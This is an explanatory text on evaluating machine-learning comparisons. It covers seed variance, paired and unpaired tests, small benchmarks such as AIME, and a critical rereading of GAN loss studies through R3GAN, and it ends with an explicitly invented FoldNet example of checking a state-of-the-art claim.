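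Since both groups used the same algorithm, this was a false alarm. The *p*-value is probably too small, because the test covered scores from the whole of training, and scores from one run are not independent. There are also 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and some splits may show a large difference by chance. Still, the example was uncomfortable for the field because, as *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) points out, every deep reinforcement-learning paper Henderson and colleagues reviewed had used five seeds or fewer, and some had averaged only their best runs.

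### Randomising more than the seed

Rerunning with a new seed usually leaves the data split and hyperparameters unchanged, although chance affects those too. *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues, 2021) measured each source of variance separately on five tasks involving images, text and proteins. Changing which examples went into the training and test sets caused the most variance. Changing the initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as repeating the hyperparameter search.

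Ideally, then, every repeat would have a new data split, new seeds and a new search. In their experiments, 100 such repeats took 1,070 hours, whereas tuning once and reusing the settings took 21. The cheaper repeats are not independent, though, because the shared settings may happen to suit them all well or badly. If any two repeats have correlation *ρ*, the variance of the average of *k* repeats is

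*σ*²/*k* + *ρσ*²(*k* − 1)/*k*

As *k* grows, the variance of the mean approaches *ρσ*² instead of zero. With *ρ* = 0.5, the mean of a thousand repeats is no more precise than the mean of two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues saw a similar effect when they varied only the initial weights. Even on the task where that worked best, 100 repeats were about as informative as two full repeats, in which everything varies, including the hyperparameters. Varying everything except the hyperparameters took the same amount of compute and made the 100 repeats as informative as between two and 100 full ones, depending on the task.

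### The probability that one method beats the other

With enough runs, even a tiny difference becomes statistically significant. Bouthillier and colleagues therefore suggest estimating how often the new method would beat the baseline if each ran once. Researchers can estimate this by pairing each run of the new method with a run of the baseline and counting the wins. Suppose the new method wins 23 of 29 pairs, or 79%. Randomly drawing 29 of these pairs with replacement, thousands of times, and computing the win rate each time gives a 95% interval of roughly 65% to 93%.

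They accept the new method if the lower end of the interval is above 50% and the upper end is above 75%. The requirement on the upper end is lenient, since it only means that the data haven't ruled out a true win rate of 75%. To limit both false alarms and misses to 5%, they calculate that a team needs

((1.645 + 1.645) / (√6 × 0.25))² ≈ 29 runs of each method

For two normal distributions with equal spread, a 75% win rate corresponds to a gap of 0.95 standard deviations between their means. With *σ* = 0.44, that is about 0.42 FID, so a generator that is better by that much on average would still lose a quarter of single-run comparisons.

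In simulations based on the five tasks, comparing single runs gave a false alarm about 10% of the time and missed about 75% of meaningful improvements. The proposed rule gave a false alarm about 5% of the time and missed about 30%. Comparing averages of 50 runs missed about 90%, despite using much more data, because Bouthillier and colleagues required the averages to differ by two standard deviations, a typical published gain, however many runs there were. An ordinary *t*-test requires a smaller difference as the number of runs grows. The simulation is therefore a good argument against fixed thresholds, but not against comparing averages.

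### Pairing runs by seed

If a seed helps or hurts both methods alike, running both with that seed cancels the effect. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, works out the saving. When both methods have standard deviation *σ* and their scores on the same seed have correlation *ρ*, the average difference over *n* seeds has a standard deviation of

*σ*√(2(1 − *ρ*)/*n*)

With *σ* = 0.44 and five seeds, the gap needed drops from 0.55 at *ρ* = 0 to 0.17 at *ρ* = 0.9.

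Sharma tested this on a simulated economy in which a government learns a tax policy, with or without a basic income. Correlations ranged from 0.68 to 0.99 over 22 shared seeds. When the policy was trained to balance output and equality, basic income lowered a measure of wealth inequality by 0.039 on average. The paired interval for this change was −0.052 to −0.027. Treating the same runs as unpaired widened the interval to −0.097 to 0.018, which includes zero.

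Correlations this high may be unusual. In the simulator, the seed seems to determine which of a few tax regimes the government settles into, with or without basic income. But two different network architectures have different sets of weights, so the same seed gives them unrelated starting points. Pairing can do harm when there are few runs, although Bouthillier and colleagues recommend it when in doubt because they consider it harmless. A paired test on five seeds estimates the spread from only five differences, so its factor is 2.78, compared with 2.31 for an unpaired test. If the correlation is zero, the gap needed rises from 0.64 to 0.77.

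*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) shows how to plan a paired experiment. It compares game-playing agents on 30 shared seeds and gives the number of seeds needed to detect a true gap *δ* 80% of the time:

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² *V*/*δ*²

Here *V* is the variance of the difference on one seed. Part of *V* comes from real differences between training runs, and the rest comes from the choice of game maps and luck during play. Testing on more maps shrinks only the second part, so past some point only more training runs help.

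### Small tests and many models

A small test set adds its own error to the score of a classifier or language model. If a model has probability *p* of answering each question correctly, its score on *n* questions has a standard deviation of √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*). At 50% accuracy on 30 questions, that is √(0.25/30) ≈ 0.091, or 9 percentage points, and the 95% interval is about ±18 points. With 1,000 questions, the standard deviation is 1.6 points. *Are We Learning Yet?* (Liao, Taori et al., 2021), a review of 107 survey papers, lists test sets too small to separate two models among the field's recurring failures.

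When two methods answer the same questions, only the questions on which they disagree help show which is better. In the invented table of cat-and-dog classifiers, the new method got eight more photographs right than the older one. Suppose they disagreed on 50 photographs and the new method was right on 29 of them. Chance could easily produce its lead of 29 − 21 = 8, because the standard deviation of the lead would be √50 ≈ 7 if the methods were equally accurate. If they disagreed on only eight photographs and the new method was right on all of them, chance would produce a result that one-sided, in either direction, only once in 128 tries. A team that copies a baseline's score from a paper usually can't make this check, because it doesn't have the individual answers.

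The 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, became a popular test of reasoning in language models. It has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) ran nine models 20 times each on this and two other tests. On the small tests, the same model's scores varied by 5 to 15 points without any retraining, because a language model's output is partly random.

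They then evaluated many published models under the same conditions, running each ten times on the AIME. One group was nine versions of R1-Distill 1.5B, a small reasoning model, that other teams had trained further. The original model scored 28.7% on the 2024 exam and 22.3% on the 2025 exam. The table gives the gains of four of the nine, calculated from the published averages. The numbers in brackets are the gains divided by their standard errors. A standard error is the standard deviation of an average or of a difference between averages.

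| Model after further training | Gain on 2024 exam | Gain on 2025 exam |
|---|---|---|
| Open-RS2 | 2.6 points (0.9) | 0.4 points (0.2) |
| STILL-3 | 6.0 points (2.6) | 1.7 points (0.7) |
| FastCuRL | 7.6 points (3.7) | 4.7 points (2.3) |
| DeepScaleR | 8.3 points (3.2) | 8.0 points (3.7) |

For a single comparison, a value above about 2 would be significant at the 5% level. But with nine models, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁹ = 37% if the tests are independent. The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of comparisons, which here raises the threshold to about 3. STILL-3 is below this threshold on both exams, FastCuRL exceeds it only on the older one, and DeepScaleR exceeds it on both. Hochlehnert and colleagues also concluded that DeepScaleR was the only one of these models with robust gains. The Open-RS models were originally reported to have gains of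 10% to 15% on several tests.

Other gains held up. OpenThinker, a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on reasoning written by a larger model, scored 30.5% on the 2024 exam and 26.0% on the 2025 exam. The model it was trained from scored 12.3% and 7.3%.

Averaging ten runs reduces a standard deviation of 5 points to about 1.6, but every run uses the same 30 questions and the same trained model. The results are therefore evidence about particular released models more than about the methods that produced them. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that, for a fine-tuned model on a 1,000-question test, the choice of questions accounts for about ±3.4 points of error, and the variation between training runs is roughly twice as large.

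Hardware mattered more here than for FID. Hochlehnert and colleagues ran the same models on five computing clusters, and one model's score on the 2024 exam differed by up to 8 points between clusters. With ten runs per cluster, chance could explain perhaps 4 of those points.

Testing on more datasets helps less than it seems to if each dataset counts only as a win or a loss. Bouthillier and colleagues note that papers typically use three to five datasets. Even with five, if two methods were equally good, one or the other would win on all of them 6.25% of the time.

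### When a second training run is too expensive

Researchers who pretrain language models with billions of weights rarely repeat a run. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) is an exception, using three seeds for most of its comparisons at up to 3.1 billion weights. One of its variants was worse than the control on every seed at all three training lengths, while another was better on some seeds and worse on others. At a single training length, the same result on all three seeds would be weak evidence, because one of two equally good methods would beat the other on all three by chance one time in four.

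Repeating only the smallest experiment takes less compute. For *ReScraper* (2026), a method of cleaning web text for pretraining, the researchers trained a model with 400 million weights five times on their own data and five times on a competitor's. The average scores were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations just under 0.004, and the worst run on the ReScraper data scored higher than the best run on the competitor's. The difference is therefore unlikely to be luck at that size. Applying the same spread to larger models is an assumption, although the stable percentages in the FID study give it some support.

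Repeating one representative configuration with different seeds can also show which conclusions might change between runs. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) relies mainly on single runs but adds two seeds for one setup. The method's large gains on two language benchmarks, HellaSwag and LAMBADA, appeared with all three seeds. Its effect on BLiMP, a test of grammar, ranged from −0.3 to +0.9 points, so a single run could have shown either a loss or a gain.

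A team with only one run can still roughly gauge how much a benchmark's scores would vary between runs by checking how much they vary across the last few checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training). In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) trained 20 models with a billion weights each, varying the initial weights in ten and the data order in the other ten. Benchmarks whose scores varied more between the final checkpoints of one run also varied more between runs (*R*² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order). Averaging the scores of several late checkpoints removes some of this noise and takes little extra compute.

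That correlation shows which benchmarks are noisy, but it doesn't make the spread between checkpoints a valid error bar for the method, because a lucky run may be lucky at all its late checkpoints. In the FID study, the ranking of seeds just over halfway through training already correlated with the final ranking at 0.65 to 0.81.

The checkpoints are more useful for choosing a benchmark. Heineman and colleagues divide the spread of scores between different models by the noise within a run. On benchmarks where this ratio was high, small models' scores better predicted which training data would suit a larger model. Heineman and colleagues also recommend smoother metrics, such as perplexity instead of accuracy. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) found that perplexity was fairly stable across eight seeds for models with 1.3 billion weights, while many benchmark accuracies varied widely. However,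 it warns that perplexity alone is an unreliable guide to what a model can do.

If the spread between runs has been published for a similar model, a team can use that figure. For a generator like SiT with an FID near 15, a standard deviation of 1.3% means that a lead between two single runs has to be at least about 0.54 FID to be distinguishable from run-to-run variation. With a smaller lead, the team can say that it found no clear difference, but not that the two methods are equally good.

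## GAN variants compared under one budget

By 2017 researchers had proposed many replacements for the original GAN loss, usually with results that favoured the replacement. *Are GANs Created Equal?* (Lucic, Kurach and colleagues, 2017) compared seven GAN losses using the same metric, the same number of tuning trials and, with one exception, the same network. Later papers cite the study as evidence that the newer losses brought no consistent improvement, but its results table shows one newer loss doing better than those citations suggest.

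### What each loss promised

The 2014 paper that introduced GANs proposed two losses for the generator. If *D*(*x̂*) is the discriminator's probability that a generated image *x̂* is real, the minimax loss is the average of log(1 − *D*(*x̂*)) and the non-saturating loss is the average of −log *D*(*x̂*). Both fall as *D*(*x̂*) rises, so for a given image their gradients point in the same direction but differ in size.

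The discriminator computes a raw score *C* and turns it into a probability, *D* = 1/(1 + e^(−*C*)). For a generated image *x̂*, the slope of the minimax loss with respect to *C* is −*D*(*x̂*), and the slope of the non-saturating loss is −(1 − *D*(*x̂*)). Early in training, when the generator's images are worst, the discriminator easily classifies them as fake. If *D*(*x̂*) = 0.01, the slopes are −0.01 and −0.99, so the non-saturating loss gives the generator a gradient 99 times as large.

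The other five variants change the discriminator's task as well:

| Variant | What it changes | What it promised |
|---|---|---|
| Least-squares GAN (LSGAN) | Squared error, with a target of 1 for real images and 0 for generated ones | A smoother loss that fades more slowly |
| Wasserstein GAN (WGAN) | The discriminator outputs any number and tries to widen the gap between its averages on real and generated images; its weights stay within a small range | A loss that tracks the Wasserstein distance, the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other |
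| WGAN with gradient penalty (WGAN-GP) | A penalty replaces the limit on the weights and pulls the discriminator's slope towards 1 between real and generated images | More stable training than WGAN |
| DRAGAN | A similar slope penalty near the real images, added to the ordinary loss | Stability without the Wasserstein loss |
| BEGAN | The discriminator compresses and rebuilds images, and learns to rebuild real ones well and generated ones badly | A way to control the balance between the two networks |

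The Wasserstein variants limit the discriminator's weights or slopes because the loss approximates the Wasserstein distance only if the discriminator's output never changes faster than its input.

### One network and 100 settings per model

Lucic and colleagues used the network from InfoGAN, an earlier GAN, for every variant except BEGAN. BEGAN's discriminator has to rebuild images, so they gave it a different network with about the same number of weights. They also included a variational autoencoder (VAE), a generator trained without a discriminator. The four datasets were MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes), CIFAR-10 and CelebA (celebrities' faces).

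Lucic and colleagues drew 100 random hyperparameter settings for each model and dataset. The search covered the learning rate (from 0.00001 to 0.01), the optimizer's momentum, the number of discriminator updates per generator update (one or five), whether the discriminator used batch normalization, and any hyperparameters specific to the variant. The non-saturating GAN has none of its own, WGAN has one and BEGAN has two, so giving each model the same number of settings favours the simpler losses. They consider this fair because anyone tuning a GAN faces the same search.

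They then retrained the best setting 50 times with different initial weights. With 100 search runs and 50 reruns for each of the eight models on each of the four datasets, the total is 8 × 4 × 150 = 4,800 training runs. Reproducing all the experiments in the paper would take about 6.85 years on one graphics processor.

The table gives the average FID over the reruns, excluding outliers, plus or minus one standard deviation. The last row gives the FID between real training images and the test images.

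| Model | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax GAN | 9.8 ± 0.9 | 29.6 ± 1.6 | 72.7 ± 3.6 | 65.6 ± 4.2 |
| Non-saturating GAN | 6.8 ± 0.5 | 26.5 ± 1.6 | 58.5 ± 1.9 | 55.0 ± 3.3 |
| LSGAN | 7.8 ± 0.6 | 30.7 ± 2.2 | 87.1 ± 47.5 | 53.9 ± 2.8 |
| WGAN | 6.7 ± 0.4 | 21.5 ± 1.6 | 55.2 ± 2.3 | 41.3 ± 2.0 |
| WGAN-GP | 20.3 ± 5.0 | 24.5 ± 2.1 | 55.8 ± 0.9 | 30.0 ± 1.0 |
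| DRAGAN | 7.6 ± 0.4 | 27.7 ± 1.2 | 69.8 ± 2.0 | 42.3 ± 3.0 |
| BEGAN | 13.1 ± 1.0 | 22.9 ± 0.9 | 71.4 ± 1.6 | 38.9 ± 0.9 |
| VAE | 23.8 ± 0.6 | 58.7 ± 1.2 | 155.7 ± 11.6 | 85.7 ± 3.8 |
| Real images | 1.25 | 2.60 | 5.19 | 2.27 |

### Does the table support the conclusion?

Lucic and colleagues conclude that most models can reach similar scores with enough tuning, and they found no evidence that any variant consistently beats the non-saturating GAN. Yet WGAN has a better (lower) average score than the non-saturating GAN on all four datasets.

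On MNIST the gap is only 0.1, about one standard error, so it could easily be luck. The other three gaps are much harder to attribute to luck, and they are too large for the scores to count as similar. On Fashion-MNIST, the difference between two averages of 50 runs has a standard error of √((1.6² + 1.6²)/50) = 0.32, and WGAN leads by 5.0, or about 16 standard errors. Its leads on CIFAR-10 and CelebA are about 8 and 25 standard errors. WGAN-GP does better still on CelebA, at 30.0 against 55.0 for the non-saturating GAN.

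These standard errors measure only the variation caused by different initial weights. All 50 reruns use the same setting, the best from one random search, and a second search might have found a better one for the non-saturating GAN. A better setting could perhaps close the 3.3-point gap on CIFAR-10, but it seems unlikely to close the 13.7-point gap on CelebA.

The conclusion holds for the other variants. WGAN-GP has the best score on CelebA but three times the non-saturating GAN's FID on MNIST. BEGAN scores better than the non-saturating GAN on Fashion-MNIST and CelebA but worse on the other two datasets, and DRAGAN scores better only on CelebA. Kurach and colleagues, whose team overlaps with this study's, later summarised the study as finding "no statistically significant difference" between the recent models and the non-saturating GAN. That claim is stronger than the original wording, and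 the table contradicts it.

Four of the CelebA scores can also be arranged to separate the Wasserstein loss from the slope penalty:

| CelebA FID | No slope penalty | Slope penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary loss | 55.0 (non-saturating) | 42.3 (DRAGAN) |
| Wasserstein loss | 41.3 (WGAN) | 30.0 (WGAN-GP) |

On this dataset, the Wasserstein loss improves FID by 12 to 14 points and the gradient penalty by 11 to 13, and each effect is nearly the same with or without the other. These estimates are rough because the two penalties are applied at different points and WGAN clips its weights instead of using a penalty. They also don't carry over to the other three datasets, where the penalty made FID worse or hardly changed it.

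WGAN's advantage depended on tuning. With recommended settings, it scored 97.9 on CelebA using the Adam optimizer and 216.3 using RMSProp, compared with 41.3 after the search. The improvement from 97.9 to 41.3 is larger than the gap between the best and worst GANs in the CelebA column. Lucic and colleagues also ran a smaller search, with 50 settings per model from narrower ranges chosen on Fashion-MNIST. Those ranges also suited the non-saturating GAN on the other datasets, but WGAN was more sensitive to the change of dataset. Someone who can do only a few runs on new data may therefore prefer the older, non-saturating loss.

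### What the study leaves open

The network is small, and its images are far from realistic by this metric. The best GAN scores 30.0 on CelebA, while real photographs score 2.27. Lucic and colleagues warn that larger networks and harder datasets might produce larger differences between the losses.

They also used the test images to choose their models. Every five epochs they computed FID between 10,000 generated and 10,000 test images, then kept the lowest value in each run and used it to pick the best setting. The published scores are therefore somewhat optimistic. This probably didn't change the ranking much, since every model was selected the same way and FID varies little between samples of this size. But a model whose FID swings widely during training gains more from keeping the lowest value.

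Leaving out the outliers also makes unstable models look better than they are. LSGAN had significant outliers on MNIST and CelebA, and its standard deviation of 47.5 on CIFAR-10 suggests that some runs there also failed badly. A user who trains a model once and gets a failed run would have to train it again.

In a separate test, Lucic and colleagues trained the models on pictures of grey triangles, for which they could calculate how far each generated image was from a true triangle. That let them measure precision and recall without a feature network. The non-saturating GAN and WGAN did well. BEGAN did poorly, although it had the second-best FID on CelebA.

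### The budget curves

Lucic and colleagues also plotted the lowest FID expected from each loss after a given number of tries. They estimated it by resampling each model's 100 scores 5,000 times, and drew a band of one standard deviation around the average.

With small budgets, the uncertainty was too large for any statistically significant comparison. The uncertainty bands are probably too narrow, as Tang and colleagues' later work on this kind of resampling suggests. Over a wide range of scores, a worse loss function with a large budget also beat a better one with a small budget.

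This is the study's most secure result, and it holds whether or not WGAN is better. Lucic and colleagues therefore argue that comparing models by their lowest FID is meaningless, and they propose comparing the distribution of lowest FIDs at a fixed budget.

### Larger networks and spectral normalization

Kurach and colleagues studied larger networks in 2019. Their main experiments used a deeper residual network to generate images of faces and bedrooms at 128 by 128 pixels. Testing every combination would have required too much computation, so they varied the normalization or penalty, the loss, and the architecture one at a time. They tried 24 settings built from values in published papers, added an automatic search, and took the median of five training runs per setting.

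The most useful change was spectral normalization, which divides each of the discriminator's weight matrices by the largest factor by which it can stretch an input. For example, a matrix that can at most triple an input's length is divided by 3, so it no longer lengthens any input. This restrains the discriminator much as a slope penalty does, but without a penalty strength to tune.

Spectral normalization improved image quality with the non-saturating, least-squares and Wasserstein losses. It also needed less tuning. In one example with the non-saturating loss, at least six settings had to be tried with the gradient penalty to reach an FID below 100, while trying two with spectral normalization was enough to get a better score. Adding batch normalization to the discriminator made the results worse.

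Kurach and colleagues recommend concentrating on the non-saturating loss with spectral normalization when working with a new dataset and a limited budget. They found this loss "sufficiently stable", which is a weaker claim than saying that all losses perform equally. Their fixed training length may have favoured spectral normalization, because they observed that models with the gradient penalty would probably have improved with another 100,000 steps.

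The two studies are compatible. WGAN did better than the non-saturating GAN in a small network where nothing else constrained the discriminator. When spectral normalization constrains the discriminator under every loss, WGAN may lose part of its advantage, though neither study tested this explanation directly.

### Rankings that change with the metric

Both studies ranked image generators mainly by FID, which has its own biases. In *Evaluating Generative Adversarial Networks on Explicitly Parameterized Distributions*, O'Brien, Groh and Dubey (2018) trained 16 GAN variants on artificial data instead of images. The data came from six known distributions, such as the normal and the Laplace, with up to 128 dimensions. They tried 15 settings for each variant, with 20 trials per setting.

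Because they knew the true distribution, they could measure the error in three standard ways: by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, by its symmetric relative, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, and by the Wasserstein distance. These are some of the ranks out of 16 for Laplace data with 128 dimensions and 100,000 training examples:

| Variant | Jensen–Shannon | Kullback–Leibler | Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|
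| Hellinger GAN | 1 | 1 | 8 |
| Non-saturating GAN | 6 | 6 | 4 |
| LSGAN | 9 | 12 | 1 |
| WGAN | 14 | 10 | 12 |
| WGAN-GP | 15 | 11 | 3 |

Depending on the metric, a paper proposing LSGAN could have reported first or twelfth place from the same trained models. WGAN ranks twelfth on Wasserstein distance even though it aims to reduce that distance, so the differences in rank aren't simply due to each loss doing best on its own metric.

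O'Brien and colleagues warn that many of the differences behind such ranks are marginal, though not all are. On the Jensen–Shannon divergence, for example, WGAN-GP scored 0.341 and the Hellinger GAN 0.179, with uncertainties of about 0.02 or less. The networks were tiny, with two layers each, so the ranks are weak evidence about which loss to use for photographs, but better evidence that a ranking of GANs needs more than one metric.

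### The relativistic loss and its single seed

An ordinary discriminator judges each image on its own. Jolicoeur-Martineau (2018), in *The relativistic discriminator*, proposed that it should instead estimate whether a real image looks more realistic than a generated one:

probability = 1/(1 + e^(−(*C*(real) − *C*(generated))))

Suppose a real image has a raw score of 8 and a generated one has 7. An ordinary discriminator gives each image a probability of nearly 1 of being real. The relativistic one gives only a 0.73 probability that the real image is the more realistic, so it still has room to improve.

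The first experiments gave mixed support. On CIFAR-10, Jolicoeur-Martineau found that this paired loss had a lower FID than the standard GAN loss in two of six training setups and a higher one in the rest. The largest difference favoured the paired loss, 51.0 against 154.2 at a high learning rate. On photographs of cats, the standard loss had a slightly better lowest FID (16.6 against 19.0), but its FID jumped to 310.6 during training, while the paired loss never went above 42.1. The paired loss may therefore have been better at preventing failures than at improving runs that were already going well.

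Adding WGAN-GP's gradient penalty to the paired loss gave the best CIFAR-10 score, 25.6. But no run added the penalty to the standard loss, so the comparison can't show how much of that score came from the pairing. WGAN-GP itself scored 83.9 in the same setup and 27.8 in a setup already known to suit it.

Jolicoeur-Martineau trained every model once, with seed 1. Choosing the seed in advance prevents a researcher from picking a lucky one, but a single run can't show how much results vary between seeds. Jolicoeur-Martineau acknowledged this limit and encouraged people with more computing power to run wider tests.

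*Bridging GANs and Bayesian Neural Networks via Partial Stochasticity* (2025) later tested a relativistic GAN with five seeds and found a lot of variation. FID averaged 21.0 on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 1.7, and 101.8 on MNIST, with a standard deviation of 184.3, which suggests that some MNIST runs failed completely. The paper found relativistic GANs generally less stable than Wasserstein GANs.

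### Why R3GAN adds two penalties

Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues (2025), in *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN! A Modern Baseline GAN*, show why the paired loss can fail on its own. In their smallest example, the real data are always 0, the generator always outputs a number *θ*, and the discriminator's score is *ψx*. Training succeeds if *θ* and *ψ* both reach 0. With very small steps, the two numbers change at these rates:

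rate of *θ* = −*cψ*, rate of *ψ* = *cθ*

where *c* is positive. The rate of change of *θ*² + *ψ*² is then 2*θ*(−*cψ*) + 2*ψ*(*cθ*) = 0. The pair stays at the same distance from the solution and circles it forever.

A penalty on the discriminator's slope adds −*γψ* to the rate of *ψ*, where *γ* sets the penalty's strength. The squared distance now changes at the rate −2*γψ*², so it shrinks whenever *ψ* isn't zero, and the circle becomes an inward spiral. Unlike WGAN-GP's penalty, this one pulls the slope towards 0, because a discriminator with a nonzero slope would push a perfect generator away from the right answer.

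Huang and colleagues prove a similar result for general networks, but only for training that starts close to the solution. To see what happens from an ordinary start, they used StackedMNIST, whose images combine three handwritten digits and so have 1,000 possible combinations. They trained the same small network with two losses and two versions of the penalty, and counted the combinations it produced:

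| | Penalty on real images only | Penalty on real and generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary GAN loss | Training failed | 693 |
| Paired relativistic loss | Training failed | 1,000 |

This experiment separates the effect of the second penalty, which made training stable under either loss, from that of the paired loss, which then recovered the missing combinations. The choice of loss clearly mattered here, although the images are simple and the table doesn't show the spread between runs.

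### From StyleGAN2 to R3GAN

The resulting image generator, R3GAN, combines the paired loss and both penalties with a newer network design. Huang and colleagues built it by changing StyleGAN2 in stages. They measured FID on faces at 256 by 256 pixels and kept the size of both networks and the number of training images roughly constant.

| Version | FID | Change |
|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 7.52 | |
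| Ten special features removed | 12.46 | +4.94 |
| New loss and penalties | 11.65 | −0.81 |
| Modernized residual network | 9.95 | −1.70 |
| Wider, redesigned blocks (R3GAN) | 7.05 | −2.90 |

Of the 5.41 points gained after the features were removed, the loss accounts for 0.81, or 15%, and the network design for the other 85%. The final model beats StyleGAN2 by only 0.47, though that may still be more than chance variation between runs. *Self-Distilling Generative Adversarial Networks* (Nowinowski and Krawiec, 2026) reports scores of 3.15 and 3.21, a difference of 0.06, from two runs of a different GAN with the same settings on the same face dataset, but two runs are too few to estimate the spread reliably.

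The 15% could understate the loss's importance. Huang and colleagues argue that the new loss makes training stable enough for the modern network to work at all, and they suspect that the old network limited the new loss's benefit. Training the final network with the ordinary loss and both penalties would test this. The StackedMNIST results suggest that such a run would be stable but might produce less varied images. The published path from StyleGAN2 to R3GAN doesn't include this run, so the split between loss and network holds only for this order of changes.

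After longer training with tuned settings, R3GAN reached an FID of 2.75, against 3.78 for StyleGAN2. Part of that wider lead may come from the tuning. R3GAN's training schedule gradually changes the learning rate, the penalty strength and three other settings, although Huang and colleagues describe the model as free of tricks. R3GAN also had higher recall than StyleGAN2, 0.49 against 0.43, which is consistent with the claim that its loss improves variety.

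### Later uses of the R3GAN loss

Other researchers soon adopted the loss, though adopting it is not the same as testing it. *Adversarial Flow Models* uses it with cheaper approximations of the penalties, and *Beyond Data Scarcity Optimizing R3GAN for Medical Image Generation from Small Datasets* (2025) uses R3GAN as its base model for embryo images. *GAS* (2025) uses R3GAN to improve sampling in diffusion models.

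Hyun, Lee and Heo (2025), in *Scalable GANs with Transformers*, used R3GAN's loss to train a much larger model. Huang and colleagues hadn't tested R3GAN on ImageNet above 64 by 64 pixels. At 256 by 256, Hyun and colleagues reached an FID of 2.18 with a Transformer generator. Their main ablations remove other parts of the method, such as extra supervision inside the generator and the use of DINOv2 features, so they give little evidence of how much the loss contributed. Hyun and colleagues also found that a medium-sized model diverged at a smaller model's learning rate, so GANs still need careful tuning even with R3GAN's loss.

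*When Does Adversarial Refinement Help?* (2026) reports a negative result from adapting R3GAN to fill gaps in time series. The generator also learned from one loss for errors in the missing values and another for errors in the series' frequencies, so the result doesn't test R3GAN's relativistic loss alone.

*DMAD* (October 2026), which trains a fast image generator to imitate a slower diffusion model, suggests that the generator's loss can also affect training speed. The generator first reached an FID below 1.5 on ImageNet after 209,000 steps with a linear loss, which uses the discriminator's raw score as WGAN does, and after 354,000 steps with the non-saturating loss. The non-saturating version eventually reached 1.31, so a comparison that stopped early would exaggerate the difference.

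None of these papers repeats the 2017 experiment on a modern network, with the same penalties and the same hyperparameter search budget for the non-saturating, Wasserstein and relativistic losses. R3GAN is a strong baseline for a new GAN, but without that comparison its scores can't show which loss is best.

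## Checking a published comparison

Some claims fail on the published numbers alone, as Kurach and colleagues' summary of the 2017 GAN study did. Checking others takes longer because it requires the appendix, the code or a new training run. Working in that order and stopping once a claim fails saves time.

### An invented paper, step by step

Imagine a paper on an image classifier called FoldNet. Its abstract claims that FoldNet sets a new state of the art on five datasets thanks to its folding layers. WideNet is the strongest earlier method. The paper, FoldNet, WideNet and all the accuracies are invented:

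| Method | Birds | Cars | Flowers | Food | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 79.0 | 86.5 | 93.1 | 82.0 | 66.4 | 81.4 |
| WideNet | 84.0 | 90.5 | 95.2 | 86.1 | 70.2 | 85.2 |
| FoldNet | 84.2 | 90.1 | 95.0 | 85.9 | 75.8 | 86.2 |

The abstract claims a record for FoldNet and credits the folding layers. The record claim is doubtful because WideNet scores higher on three of the five datasets. FoldNet has the higher average only because of Textures; over the other four datasets, WideNet averages 88.95% and FoldNet 88.80%. The abstract could accurately claim the "highest average accuracy in our comparison". No row shows FoldNet without its folding layers, so the table provides no evidence about their effect.

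The next step is to trace where each baseline score came from. According to the appendix, the team copied ResNet-50's scores but reran WideNet. The rerun scored 70.2% on Textures, while WideNet's own paper reports 73.9%. With the higher score, FoldNet's average lead falls from 1.0 point to about 0.3. The two papers may have split or cropped the images differently, so the difference doesn't prove that the rerun was faulty, but it is a good reason to ask the authors.

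The appendix also lists 30 hyperparameter settings for FoldNet and one for WideNet. If the settings' scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of 30 will be about 2 points above average, so tuning alone could produce the 1-point lead.

Each score comes from a single run. The gaps on the first four datasets are 0.2 to 0.4 points and could easily be luck, whichever network scored higher. The 5.6-point gap on Textures is probably too big to be luck, so a reader should suspect a difference in how the team trained the two networks.

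That makes the Textures settings the first file to open in the code. According to the paper, every network learned from scratch, but these settings load FoldNet with weights pretrained on ImageNet. A reader with more time can compare the two methods' settings line by line, check that test images play no part in training or model selection, and look for the script that produces the table. It also helps to check whether the authors released their training code and whether other users have reported problems reproducing the results. *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility* (2026) considers both and includes a study of code availability at five conferences.

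Nearly all of the lead comes from Textures, so rerunning the whole table would be wasteful. The smallest useful experiment is to train FoldNet on Textures without the pretrained weights, using three seeds and several learning rates, because the published rate may suit only the pretrained network. If accuracy falls to about 70%, pretraining produced the lead. If it falls only to 73%, pretraining explains part of the lead. If it stays near 76%, pretraining doesn't explain the lead, and the next run should replace the folding layers with ordinary ones.

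### Winning on average and losing on most tasks

FoldNet's problem is common on real leaderboards. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, examined ten of them, covering language, speech, images, video, tables and time series. For every pair among the top models (usually 20 per leaderboard), Oh took the one with the better average and applied three tests:

- It wins on more than 60% of the tasks.
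- Its average lead is more than 0.2 times the standard deviation of its lead across tasks.
- Reversing the ranking requires removing more than 20% of the tasks.

FoldNet fails the first test because it wins on 40% of its datasets. It passes the second because its average lead over WideNet is 1.0 and the standard deviation of that lead is 2.58, a ratio of 0.39. It fails the third because removing one dataset in five reverses the ranking.

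On the most stable leaderboard, a set of 57 exam subjects for language models, the better model failed at least one test in 39% of pairs. On the least stable, for time-series forecasting, the figure was 75%. Failures on the exam leaderboard were most frequent among the top ten models, where claims of a record are most likely.

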